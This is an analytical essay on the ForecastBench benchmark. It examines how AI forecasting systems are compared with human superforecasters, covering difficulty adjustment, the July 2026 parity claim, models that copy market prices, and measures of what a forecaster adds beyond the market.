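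Experiments on other tasks have mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested whether a model can identify its own mistakes on multiple-choice questions by checking its answers. On a set of science questions, a Qwen model had an error rate of 36.9% on the 80% of answers ranked highest by the average probability it gave to their words. Ranking the answers by the model's checks instead reduced this to 27.1%. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the same change reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a simpler ranking by total probability did better, at 37.5%. A method that identifies mistakes well on one kind of question may therefore do much worse on another.

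*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested three trained models on sorting items from eight fields into four classes, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. In most combinations of model and field, accuracy reached at least 80% on the model's most confident answers, which made up some modest share of the total. But most fields had only 200 items, so the most confident 10% were 20 answers, and 80% accuracy on that many has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

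Event forecasts may be harder to sort in this way, since even a perfectly informed forecaster can't know how an even-odds question will turn out. ForecastBench publishes every entry's forecasts, so researchers could start by sorting them by their distance from 50% and plotting the curves.

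## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A test that runs for years has to rank entrants who had no questions in common. Superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. By 20 April 2026, their score covered 521 dataset results and 56 market questions. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, had a score covering 1,421 dataset results and 200 market questions, all from later rounds.

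Differences between questions can easily affect scores far more than differences between forecasters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, analysed 12 AI forecasting set-ups that each attempted 400 ForecastBench questions five times. The question accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and the set-up for less than 3%. The set-ups were probably more alike than the entries on a public leaderboard, but a forecaster who got an easy set of questions would still have a large advantage.

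The safest remedy is to compare two forecasters only on questions that both answered. Murphy's system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index over two past rounds, while xAI's Grok 4.20 entered only the first round and scored 70.5. On that round alone, Murphy's system scored 71.9. Half of its apparent lead therefore came from the second round's questions, and the remaining 1.4 points were not statistically significant. Nobody can compare superforecasters with current AI systems this way, because the two groups have answered none of the same questions.

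Human tournaments have a milder version of the problem, since people choose their own questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) took each person's Brier score on a question, subtracted the average score on that question and divided by the standard deviation. This works if similar people answer every question. If only experts attempt a hard question, their average score makes it look easier than it is, and they get too little credit for answering it well.

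### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute set out the method in a 2025 technical report, *ForecastBench: An Updated Ranking Methodology*. Murphy restates the formula for each question:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

The institute then averages the adjusted scores, and a lower average is still better. Adding back the average difficulty means that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything still scores 0.25.

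For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty with a two-way model:

Brier score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise.

The forecaster effect is how well or badly a forecaster does in general, and the question effect is how hard the question is. A computer can estimate both by starting with a guess at the forecaster effects, subtracting them from the scores, and averaging what is left on each question to estimate its difficulty. It then subtracts the difficulties from the original scores to get better estimates of the forecaster effects, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

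In the following example, superforecasters answer Questions 1 and 2, a new system answers only Question 3, and an old model answers all three. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores contain no noise.

| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Old model | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
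| New system | – | – | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The new system has by far the best raw average, but it answered only the easiest question. The old model averages 0.16 across the three questions. Judging by its scores, Question 1 is 0.02 easier than average, Question 2 is 0.08 harder and Question 3 is 0.06 easier. After adjusting for these differences, the superforecasters score 0.12 on both of their questions and the new system scores 0.14 on its one. The superforecasters therefore rank first, beating the old model by 0.04, while the new system beats it by 0.02.

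On the Tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due, so no old model is needed as a link. If the price of a rate cut is 70% and the bank cuts, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a Brier score of 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market. If the bank doesn't cut, the forecaster scores 0.64 and the market 0.49, so the forecaster is 0.15 worse. Copying the due-date price exactly would always give a difference of zero. On the Baseline leaderboard, where models see no prices, the institute uses the two-way model for market questions as well, according to Dominus.

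The adjustment leaves the Brier score proper as long as forecasters can't influence the difficulty, but on a small market they might be able to. By the formula for misreporting, pushing a well-calibrated price 30 percentage points up or down raises the question's expected difficulty by 0.3² = 0.09, although the actual difficulty falls if the question resolves the way the price was pushed. Doing this on ten of an entry's 200 market questions would improve its adjusted score by about 0.0045 on average. Everyone else who answered those questions would gain equally, so the trick would only help against entrants from other rounds, such as the superforecasters. There is no evidence that anyone has tried it. An organiser could make it harder by using the average price over several days, though that price would be slightly out of date.

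### When a forecaster's lead depends on difficulty

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over others is the same on easy and hard questions. In the example, the new system beat the old model by 0.02 on the easiest question, so the method assumes the same lead on the other two. Suppose its lead would have been 0.04 on Question 1 and 0.06 on Question 2. It would then have averaged 0.12 over all three questions, tying with superforecasters who had a constant lead of 0.04 over the old model. The scores in the table would be the same, because the new system never answered the harder questions, so nobody could detect the mistake from them.

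Dominus tested the assumption on 423,396 forecasts for resolved market questions. When the market's squared error was 0.1 higher on one question than on another, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. An entrant whose questions have a market error of 0.30 will therefore typically get an adjusted score 0.065 better than an equally skilled entrant whose questions have a market error of 0.10.

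Part of this effect is predictable before a question resolves. Dominus also grouped the questions by price and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was close to 50%. The difference between the most and least certain groups was 0.035. An entrant scored relative to the market could therefore gain by picking uncertain questions, whereas a raw Brier score rewards picking near-certain ones. ForecastBench's 95% coverage rule largely prevents this within a round.

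The superforecasters might have benefited if their 2024 questions happened to be unusually uncertain. Their adjusted score on market questions, before the average difficulty is added back, is −0.0173, which means their squared error was 0.0173 lower than the market's. To correct for the mix of prices, Dominus used the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically indistinguishable from it. Among these entries, the difference between the most and least certain groups of questions was only 0.013. The correction changed the superforecasters' score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so their mix of questions had made their score very slightly worse.

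This is reassuring, but the correction accounts only for the market's forecasts, not for how the questions turned out. The market's squared error averaged 0.100 on the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions, compared with 0.077 across all resolved market questions. That difference alone would improve the average forecaster's adjusted score by about 0.008, nearly half of the superforecasters' lead over the market, though the superforecasters probably gain less from it. Still, with only 57 questions, a few surprising outcomes could account for part of their lead.

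A more flexible statistical model could relax the assumption. *An IRT forecasting model* estimates forecasters' skill and events' difficulty together, and allows some events to separate good forecasters from bad ones more sharply than others. But such a model has more quantities to estimate, so it needs more forecasts on each question. Any estimate of how a new system would have done on questions from 2024 would still be a guess.

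### Linking 2024 to 2026

On dataset questions, the comparison between superforecasters and a current system depends on a chain of models that entered the test between them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged this in October 2025, when superforecasters led GPT-4.5 by 0.081 to 0.101 on the adjusted score. Superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had no questions in common, so their relative performance was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

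Errors build up along such a chain. If the comparison between one group of models and the next has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error is 0.014 after two steps and 0.02 after four, which is as large as the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5. The 0.01 is only illustrative, and a model with thousands of forecasts would give a smaller error. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, some superforecasters warned that each layer of statistical bridging adds uncertainty, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

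Ageing models could also bias the chain in one direction. The two-way model assumes that a forecaster's ability stays constant, but a language model without web access has less information about current events as its training data get older. If an old model scores 0.20 on questions from 2024 and 0.21 on equally hard questions a year later, only because its training data are out of date, the method would overestimate the difficulty of the later questions by 0.01. This would improve the adjusted score of every newer system by 0.01 relative to the superforecasters.

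Dominus reports that the institute limits this by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. A model can still lose some accuracy within that year, and the losses add up if each model in the chain ages before the next one replaces it. A stricter limit would leave fewer models to link one round to the next.

On market questions, the link is the market, so the method assumes that prices in 2026 are as accurate as prices in 2024 were. If markets have improved, perhaps because traders now use AI, a current system faces a tougher standard than the superforecasters did, which would bias the comparison in favour of the humans.

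ForecastBench compares current AI systems with human superforecasters only indirectly, though readers who see only the leaderboard may not realise this. The models in the first round answered the same questions as the superforecasters, but current systems have not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, nevertheless describes the benchmark as offering a "direct comparison to human superforecasters".

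### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had stayed at about −0.0173. This happened because the institute adds the average question difficulty back to the adjusted score before converting the result to the index, and that average had risen. More questions had resolved by August, and the market had been less accurate on them than on the earlier ones. The table shows the calculation, using Dominus's figures.

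| Step | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' squared error minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of all resolved market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum of the two | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.197 | 0.244 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters' actual forecasts on the 57 questions had a raw Brier score of 0.083, which converts to an index of 71.2, different from both of the indices above.

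Every entry gets the same addition on a given day, so the addition doesn't change that day's ranking. But comparing index values from different days can be badly misleading. On the same day in August, Cassi's latest system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Comparing the system's August score with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would make the system look worse than them.

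The change also hid most of AI systems' progress. The best AI index on market questions rose only 0.8 points, from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August. With August's average difficulty, April's best system would have scored about 71.8, so the improvement on a constant scale was nearly five points.

The ratio between two scores also changes with the average difficulty. In April, Good Judgment compared Brier scores of 0.059 for the AI system and 0.039 for the superforecasters, so the AI system's error was about 50% larger. Both scores included the average difficulty. With August's average, the same forecasts would score 0.079 and 0.060, and the AI system's error would be only 33% larger.

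Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score without the average difficulty. This number doesn't drift, but readers may find it odd that a good score is slightly negative. An organiser who prefers the index could calculate it with the average difficulty from a fixed date and publish that date. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus instead ranks AI models by their skill relative to GPT-4o, whose level it sets to zero, so a harder set of questions doesn't automatically lower everyone's score.

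### The July 2026 parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July announcement on these adjusted scores. It calculated how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This would happen 41% of the time for Cassi's system, 15% and 16% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. All four percentages are too high to rule out equal accuracy.

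The institute cautioned that the statistical extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time and that the results could change as more questions resolve. Many of the 95% confidence intervals overlapped substantially, so it considered the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI having overtaken them.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of parity when the test could easily miss one. In Dominus's August data, Cassi's system had an adjusted market score of −0.0220 and the superforecasters had −0.0173, a difference of 0.0047 in Cassi's favour. The intervals he gives for the two scores imply a 95% margin of error of about 0.024 on that difference, so Cassi's system could be anywhere from 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. A deficit of 0.020 would be as large as the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, which the institute did not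 regard as parity. To claim parity more convincingly, an organiser would have to state in advance the largest difference that would count as parity, such as 0.01, and show that the whole interval falls within that limit.

Luck may also raise the best AI score because so many systems enter. One superforecaster in the February survey wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The published interval for Cassi's overall index in April implies a standard error of about 0.5 points. If 20 equally good systems each had an error of that size, the best would typically score about one point above its true level. The real effect is probably smaller, since systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together. The superforecasters led by 3.0 points overall in April, so this effect alone couldn't have closed the gap.

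Good Judgment objects that the institute compared continuously improving AI systems with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. The old baseline is a problem because a long chain of comparisons connects it to current AI systems, and because superforecasters may have improved since 2024, for example by using AI themselves. The age of the forecasts does not by itself put the superforecasters at a disadvantage, because they were predicting events that were still in the future, as the AI systems do now.

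Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It says they also faced many questions under severe time pressure. Good Judgment did not help design the study, but it understands that about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in even its most basic client work.

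The number of people probably matters less than how they worked. If individual forecasts vary independently around a shared average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, averaging 16 of them instead of eight improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0014. Discussion and updating could help more, because discussion can correct shared mistakes and updating brings in new information. We can't tell from the 2024 forecasts how much they would have helped. The July claim is therefore about the median of several superforecasters working mostly alone, which is a lower standard than the best a human team could do.

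Another objection is that the comparison was unfair to the AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the October 2025 article by Bastani and colleagues pointed out that the article compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. This was a fair criticism of the comparison with GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

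Other evidence makes rough parity between AI and human forecasters more plausible. Wilson found no significant difference between professionals and bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison, where both answered the same new questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. A year earlier, he had argued that they couldn't compete with the best people. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in his new conclusion, as Good Judgment has in the opposite one.

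I think the July results support the claim that the best AI systems forecast ForecastBench's questions about as well as a small group of superforecasters who didn't work as a team. They don't rule out a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 Brier points, which was the size of the gap between superforecasters and the best models a year earlier.

### What a new human round would need

The institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. After talking to people at the institute, Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans, and he still cited the July announcement.

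If current AI systems answer the same questions on the same day, the new round will not need difficulty adjustment, at least at first. Hard questions and surprising outcomes will affect both sides, so much of their effect will cancel out.

The round also needs enough questions. The superforecasters' 2024 market score is based on 57 resolved questions and has a 95% margin of error of about 0.017. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about 170 resolved questions. After two years, 57 of the original 90 market questions had resolved, so at that rate the institute would have to ask about 270 to reach that precision by late 2028. It could get the result sooner by choosing questions with earlier deadlines, but the result would then apply only to short-term forecasts.

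Good Judgment expects a single new round to "merely reset the clock", because the human forecasts would immediately start to age again. It would prefer a continuing competition in which people update their forecasts. That would cost much more, since superforecasters would have to keep working on the questions for months. A cheaper option is to ask a small group of them to answer 30 or 40 questions each quarter, alongside the AI systems. Each quarter's results would be noisy, but they could be pooled, and AI forecasts would never have to be compared with human forecasts made more than three months earlier.

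## Forecasters that copy market prices

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best AI score on ForecastBench's market questions, although several newer models had entered since its release in February. Bastani and colleagues traced this score to copying market prices. ForecastBench includes the market price in the prompt for its Tournament leaderboard, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

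Copying works because market prices are usually more accurate than a model's own estimates. By the earlier formula for misreporting, a forecast that differs from the true probability by e adds e² to the expected Brier score. Suppose the price is typically 5 percentage points from the true probability and the model's own estimate is 20 points from it, with independent errors. Copying the price then adds about 0.0025 to the expected score, while using the model's own estimate adds about 0.04.

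| Forecast | Typical error | Added to the expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 20 points | 0.0400 |
| Plain average of the estimate and the price | 10 points | 0.0106 |
| Price, copied | 5 points | 0.0025 |
| Best blend (94% price, 6% own estimate) | 4.9 points | 0.0024 |

Copying the market price gets almost all of the available gain. The best blend is barely better and would typically differ from the price by only about one point, so it would look much like copying.

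Copying can also hide progress, because a copier's score improves only if the market's score does. On market questions, the best models improved by 0.015 Brier points a year on the Tournament leaderboard, compared with 0.036 on the Baseline leaderboard, where models saw no prices.

### Scoring open questions against the crowd

Copying was even more profitable while ForecastBench scored open market questions against the latest crowd forecast, as described earlier.

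Suppose 60 of a test's 100 market questions are still open. One entrant copied the market prices it was shown, which have since moved by 5 points, so it scores 0.0025 on each open question. An equally accurate entrant forecasts independently and is typically 15 points from the crowd, so it scores 0.0225 on each. If both score 0.084 on the 40 resolved questions, the copier averages 0.035 overall and the independent forecaster 0.047. That lead of 0.012 is most of a year's progress on market questions, and it disappears once every question has resolved.

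Karger and colleagues still described this rule in a conference presentation in April 2025. The rule was apparently no longer in use by August 2026, when the superforecasters' published market score matched the score calculated from their 57 resolved questions alone.

### What the shown price is worth

ForecastBench has run many models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. In Karger and colleagues' first ranking on the 200 questions that people also answered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came third with the price and ninth without it. Its score on market questions (lower is better) was 0.107 with the price and 0.133 without, while its score on dataset questions was 0.138 both times.

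In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, analysed 46 such pairs from the same round, covering 17 base models. With the price in the prompt, all 17 models gave forecasts closer to it, typically by about 8 percentage points, and got better Brier scores, typically by 0.033. Of the 15 set-ups with the best scores on market questions, 14 were given the price. The price itself scored 0.069, better than all 130 set-ups in the round. The best set-up, a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100.

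In August 2026, the pseudonymous writer Dominus published a reanalysis that included 30 paired runs of ForecastBench's own models, with and without the market price, covering 2,916 matched forecasts. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of the 30 pairs, by a median of 15.7 points on the Brier Index (higher is better). Without it, the models' median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%.

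Both analyses found that forecasts score better when the model sees the market price, but they differ on how much. The median indices in Dominus's data correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it, an improvement four times as large as Vaticinus's 0.033. The analyses used different rounds and models, which may explain the difference, but the benefit clearly varies.

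### The score for submitting the price unchanged

A model can gain 16 points from seeing the market price and still do worse than if it had just submitted that price. Dominus calculated the index from submitting the shown price on every question, to check whether a forecaster had improved on it.

Market prices on the day forecasts are due had an average Brier score of 0.0769 over all resolved market questions. The shown price is ten days older and, as described earlier, scored about 0.0076 worse, which brings its Brier score to 0.0845. On the Brier Index, that is 1 − √0.0845, or 70.93%.

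| Forecaster, August 2026 | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, no price shown (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Shown price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Due-date price, submitted unchanged | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the shown price would have. Another 35 beat the shown price but not the due-date price. These forecasters may have improved on the price they saw with their own analysis, but they could also have scored this well by looking up a newer price.

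Dominus then tested whether these differences could be due to luck. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, he drew 2,000 random samples from its questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated its average score relative to the market each time. Because some entries would look better or worse than the market by chance, he used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

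Dominus says the 442 entries scored worse than the price they were "handed", but the test compared them with the due-date price. An entry that exactly copied the price it was shown would on average score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they were shown. The absence of any significant winner is also weaker evidence than it seems, because correcting for 527 tests makes a small advantage very hard to detect, especially for an entry with only 50 or 60 resolved questions.

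Without the correction, two forecasters, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), clearly beat the due-date price. Dominus argues that testing these two without the correction is fair because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the test from the start as its human benchmark. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out in July for its high score on many of the same questions. Its p-value therefore still reflects a search for the best of hundreds of entries.

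### Telling copying from agreement

Dominus warns that a forecast's resemblance to a market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, and a system could reach the same number by looking up a live price or by reading the same news as traders.

A forecaster can also reach a correlation of 0.994 with market prices while disagreeing noticeably with the market wherever the outcome is in doubt. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Suppose these are split evenly between the two extremes, and a forecaster matches the price on all of them. Suppose also that the other prices are spread evenly between 5% and 95%, and that the forecaster differs from each by 6 points in a random direction. Its correlation with the prices would still be about 0.994.

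Near-certain questions also affect the other signs of copying. Dominus counts a forecast as copied if it is within half a percentage point of the market price, the threshold Bastani and colleagues used. By that measure, an anonymous entry called red-lizard matched the market on 67% of its forecasts and another, blue-turtle, on 58%. But if the market price is 0.7%, an independent forecast of 1% also counts as copied. An organiser should report matches separately for questions priced between, say, 10% and 90%, where a match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence.

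The ten-day gap between the two prices allows a better test. Suppose the price rises from 40% to 60% between the day it goes into the prompt and the day forecasts are due. A forecast of 40% suggests that the system copied the prompt, while 60% suggests that it found the newer price or read the same news as traders. Dominus had both prices for more than 3,000 questions, so researchers could sort the entries this way.

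For models without web access, an organiser can show each model the market price on a random half of the questions. The difference in accuracy between the halves shows how much that model depends on the price. Each accuracy estimate is less precise, however, because it uses only half the questions.

### Why withholding the price doesn't work

ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard withholds prices, which prevents copying as long as the models can't search. But Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models could find the relevant markets without being told to. Copying the current price could also give better forecasts than copying the older one in a prompt, because the current price is more accurate. In Dominus's data, using the newer price improves the score by 1.3 points on the index. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

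A model blocked from the four platforms that supply the questions could still copy odds from elsewhere, because other markets and bookmakers often price the same events and news articles quote their odds. Paleka and colleagues add that human forecasts may already be in a model's training data. Their example is a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model trained in 2024 could have learned the crowd's view without searching for it.

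An organiser can cut off web access, but then the models can't read the news either. The test would measure how well a model reasons from old information, which is useful to researchers but a poor guide to how well a product with web search would forecast.

### Hiding forecasts and avoiding markets

If an organiser collects human forecasts itself, it can hide them. Metaculus hid its professional forecasters' answers in spring 2026, so the best bots can't have come close to the professionals' performance by copying them. But other people's forecasts can still be public. For example, one question that season was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and financial analysts publish estimates of that.

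Another option is to ask questions that no market covers. Few people bet on whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average, so a system answering ForecastBench's dataset questions on riots has to make its own estimate. But developers can learn the templates used for the dataset questions, and markets do cover some of these questions. For example, futures prices imply a forecast of interest rates.

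*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) shows how much a system's score can depend on whether such a price exists. Wang's program chooses between several methods according to the evidence available. When a question came with an informative market price, the program generally used a method that relied partly on that price. The reported experiments did not use live web search. On 70 Polymarket questions, the program had a Brier score of 0.017, equivalent to an index of 87. On 192 questions about share prices, it scored 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

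The Polymarket outcomes were probably close to settled when the program answered, so its score of 0.017 does not show that it forecasts better than superforecasters, who scored 0.083 on different questions. The same method scored 0.232 on 11 questions from Metaculus, though that is too few to show much.

A third option is to collect forecasts before a market opens. The organiser writes a question, has entrants submit their forecasts, and only then posts the question on a prediction market. Entrants therefore have no price for that question to copy, and their forecasts can be compared with the market's first prices. The comparison would slightly favour the market, because traders would have more recent news. Entrants could still use prices from related markets. For example, if a market already gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election, entrants could use that price to help forecast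 who will be finance minister. The organiser would also have to write its own questions, whereas ForecastBench can draw hundreds from existing platforms every two weeks.

### Moving the price on a small market

When an organiser uses market prices in a test, entrants may have a reason to trade on those markets. Moving a price on a busy market is expensive, but a small bet can move a market with few traders, and on Manifold people bet with play money.

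The early rule for open questions gave entrants the most direct way to improve their scores by moving market prices. An entrant that had forecast 30% on a question where the market price was 60% had a provisional score of 0.09. Pushing the price down to 40% would have cut that score to 0.01 until other traders moved the price back or the question resolved.

An entrant could also try to mislead rivals that copy market prices by moving those prices. If the true chance is 20% and someone pushes the shown price from 20% to 50%, everyone who copies it will score 0.3² = 0.09 worse on that question, on average. ForecastBench's schedule makes this difficult. According to Karger and colleagues, the organisers draw the questions ten days before forecasts are due but release them to AI developers only on the due date. A developer would therefore have to move prices on many markets without knowing which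 questions the test would include.

The due-date price is more exposed to manipulation, because entrants have the questions by then and moving the price would change the difficulty adjustment described earlier. An organiser could prevent this by measuring difficulty with the older price shown to entrants. But then an entrant who copied the due-date price would appear to beat the market by 0.0076 on average. Requiring a minimum number of traders avoids that problem, but it removes obscure questions, where the market price is least likely to reflect the answer already.

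### When using the price is legitimate

The human superforecasters also saw a market price with each of their 90 market questions in 2024, and some of their written explanations refer to it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another moved their forecast towards the crowd's because the crowd's was more confident.

The superforecasters also did better than the market prices. On 56 market questions, Vaticinus gives their median forecast a Brier score of 0.087 and the market price 0.131. On 57 questions, Dominus gives them 0.083 and the price 0.100. The two price scores probably differ mainly because Dominus used the price on the due date, while Vaticinus appears to have used the older price that the superforecasters saw. If so, anyone could have gained about 0.03 of their 0.044 lead over the older price by looking up the newer one, though the extra question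 in Dominus may account for some of that 0.03.

A good forecaster should use a market price when there is one. In the example at the start of this section, a forecaster that ignored the price would score about 0.04 worse on average than one that copied it. Someone who needs the most accurate probability has no reason to prefer a system that ignores markets. Paleka and colleagues accept that human forecasters also see the crowd's forecast, but point out that people have an incentive to beat it. They propose making the price available to everyone and measuring each system's advantage over it.

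Market prices are usually free to look up, so a system that only repeats them has little value to a client. It also can't help with questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time. Copying becomes gaming when someone presents the system's score as evidence of how well it forecasts without a market price.

Good Judgment complains that the institute's July announcement of likely parity did not mention copying, and that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently. Dominus calculated that copying every shown price would give an index of 70.9, and copying every due-date price 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so it either did more than copy or was lucky. It may well use crowd forecasts as one input. An earlier entry from the company was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests an adjustment based on the crowd. The institute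 writes that the current system also searches for recent information.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. This account comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts. The comparison was a backtest covering decisions from November 2024, with controls to keep later knowledge out of the AI's forecasts.

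The AI did about as well as the market, and its written explanations suggest that this was because it drew on market prices. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting stated that the forecast depended heavily on trackers of market prices. Its forecast for September 2025, made a week ahead of the decision, started from two such sources, Polymarket and a tool that converts futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have "the judgment to see where the market errs".

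Good Judgment contrasts this with its own superforecasters, who gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Fed did cut, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgment. If the market was at 92%, their Brier score was only 0.006 better than the market's. Had the Fed not cut, it would have been 0.15 worse. Answering 100% was the better choice only if the true chance was above 96%, and one outcome can't show whether it was. The Fed normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the whole test can have included only about 14 decisions.

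The newspaper's longer record is better evidence that people can improve on this market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an article by Joel Suss, a data journalist at the Financial Times, which found that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024–2025. Suss writes, in a passage reproduced in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, that they also beat the market in 2023.

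Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will follow the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung sharply towards no further rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. The argument holds for a system that only copies the price, but a system can also use the price as one piece of evidence and depart from it when it has a reason to. The newspaper's test doesn't show whether the AI could do that, because a forecaster that copied the market on every decision would also have tied with it.

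## Measuring what a forecaster adds to the market price

A forecaster that scores as well as the market may have copied the price, or may have been equally accurate using different information. Only the second kind of forecast helps someone who can already look up the price, because combining the two can produce a better forecast. Researchers have tried to measure what a forecaster adds to the price by subtracting the price's score from the forecaster's, running regressions, testing forecasts in combination with the price, and counting trading profit.

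### Subtracting the price's score

The simplest measure is the market price's Brier score minus the forecaster's. If the price scores 0.10, a forecaster who scores 0.09 has a gain of 0.01, and one who copies the price has a gain of zero. A positive gain means the forecaster beat the price, and most ForecastBench entries don't. But if everyone answers the same questions, ranking forecasters by gain gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

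To prove this, let Aᵢ be the price's Brier score on question i and Bᵢ the forecaster's. The forecaster's average gain is

average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) = average of Aᵢ − average of Bᵢ.

The average of Aᵢ depends only on the questions and their prices, so it is the same for every forecaster. The average of Bᵢ is the forecaster's ordinary Brier score. Ranking forecasters from largest gain to smallest therefore always gives the same order as ranking them from lowest Brier score to highest.

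Vaticinus Research confirmed this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It tested 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, and the rankings by Brier score and by gain matched exactly in every round. In the July 2024 round, the version of GPT-4o that led on both measures still did worse than the market price.

Subtracting the price's score can change the ranking when forecasters answer different questions. Among 23 superforecasters in that round, one ranked 15th on the Brier score but first on gain, because the price was inaccurate on the questions that person answered. The subtraction corrects for such differences in difficulty, which is why ForecastBench uses it for market questions. If an organiser adjusts for difficulty with the two-way model described earlier, subtracting the price's score first makes no difference, because the model's question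 effect already accounts for it.

Subtraction also gives no credit to a forecaster who is less accurate than the market but knows something the price doesn't reflect.

### How many questions it takes to detect a gain

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, call this gain the Alpha Score and calculate how hard it is to detect. If an event's true probability is q, the price is b and the forecast is p, the expected gain is

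(b − q)² − (p − q)².

A forecaster can therefore expect to gain at most the square of the price's error. If the price is 5 percentage points from the true probability, even someone who knew the true probability would gain only 0.0025 on average.

The expected gain on one question is small compared with the variation due to luck. The gain has a standard deviation of 2|p − b|√(q(1 − q)). If the price is 50% and a forecaster correctly puts the probability at 65%, the expected gain is 0.0225 and the standard deviation is 0.14.

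The table shows how many independent questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's figures assume even odds and forecasts that are typically 15 points from the price. The last column applies their formula to a forecaster who always gives the true probability.

| True average gain | Questions needed, forecasts 15 points from the price | Questions needed, forecasts exactly right |
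|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 309 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 618 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,237 |

A forecaster who makes small, accurate corrections to the price is easier to detect than one whose larger departures are mostly noise. But few tests have enough resolved market questions to detect a gain of 0.005.

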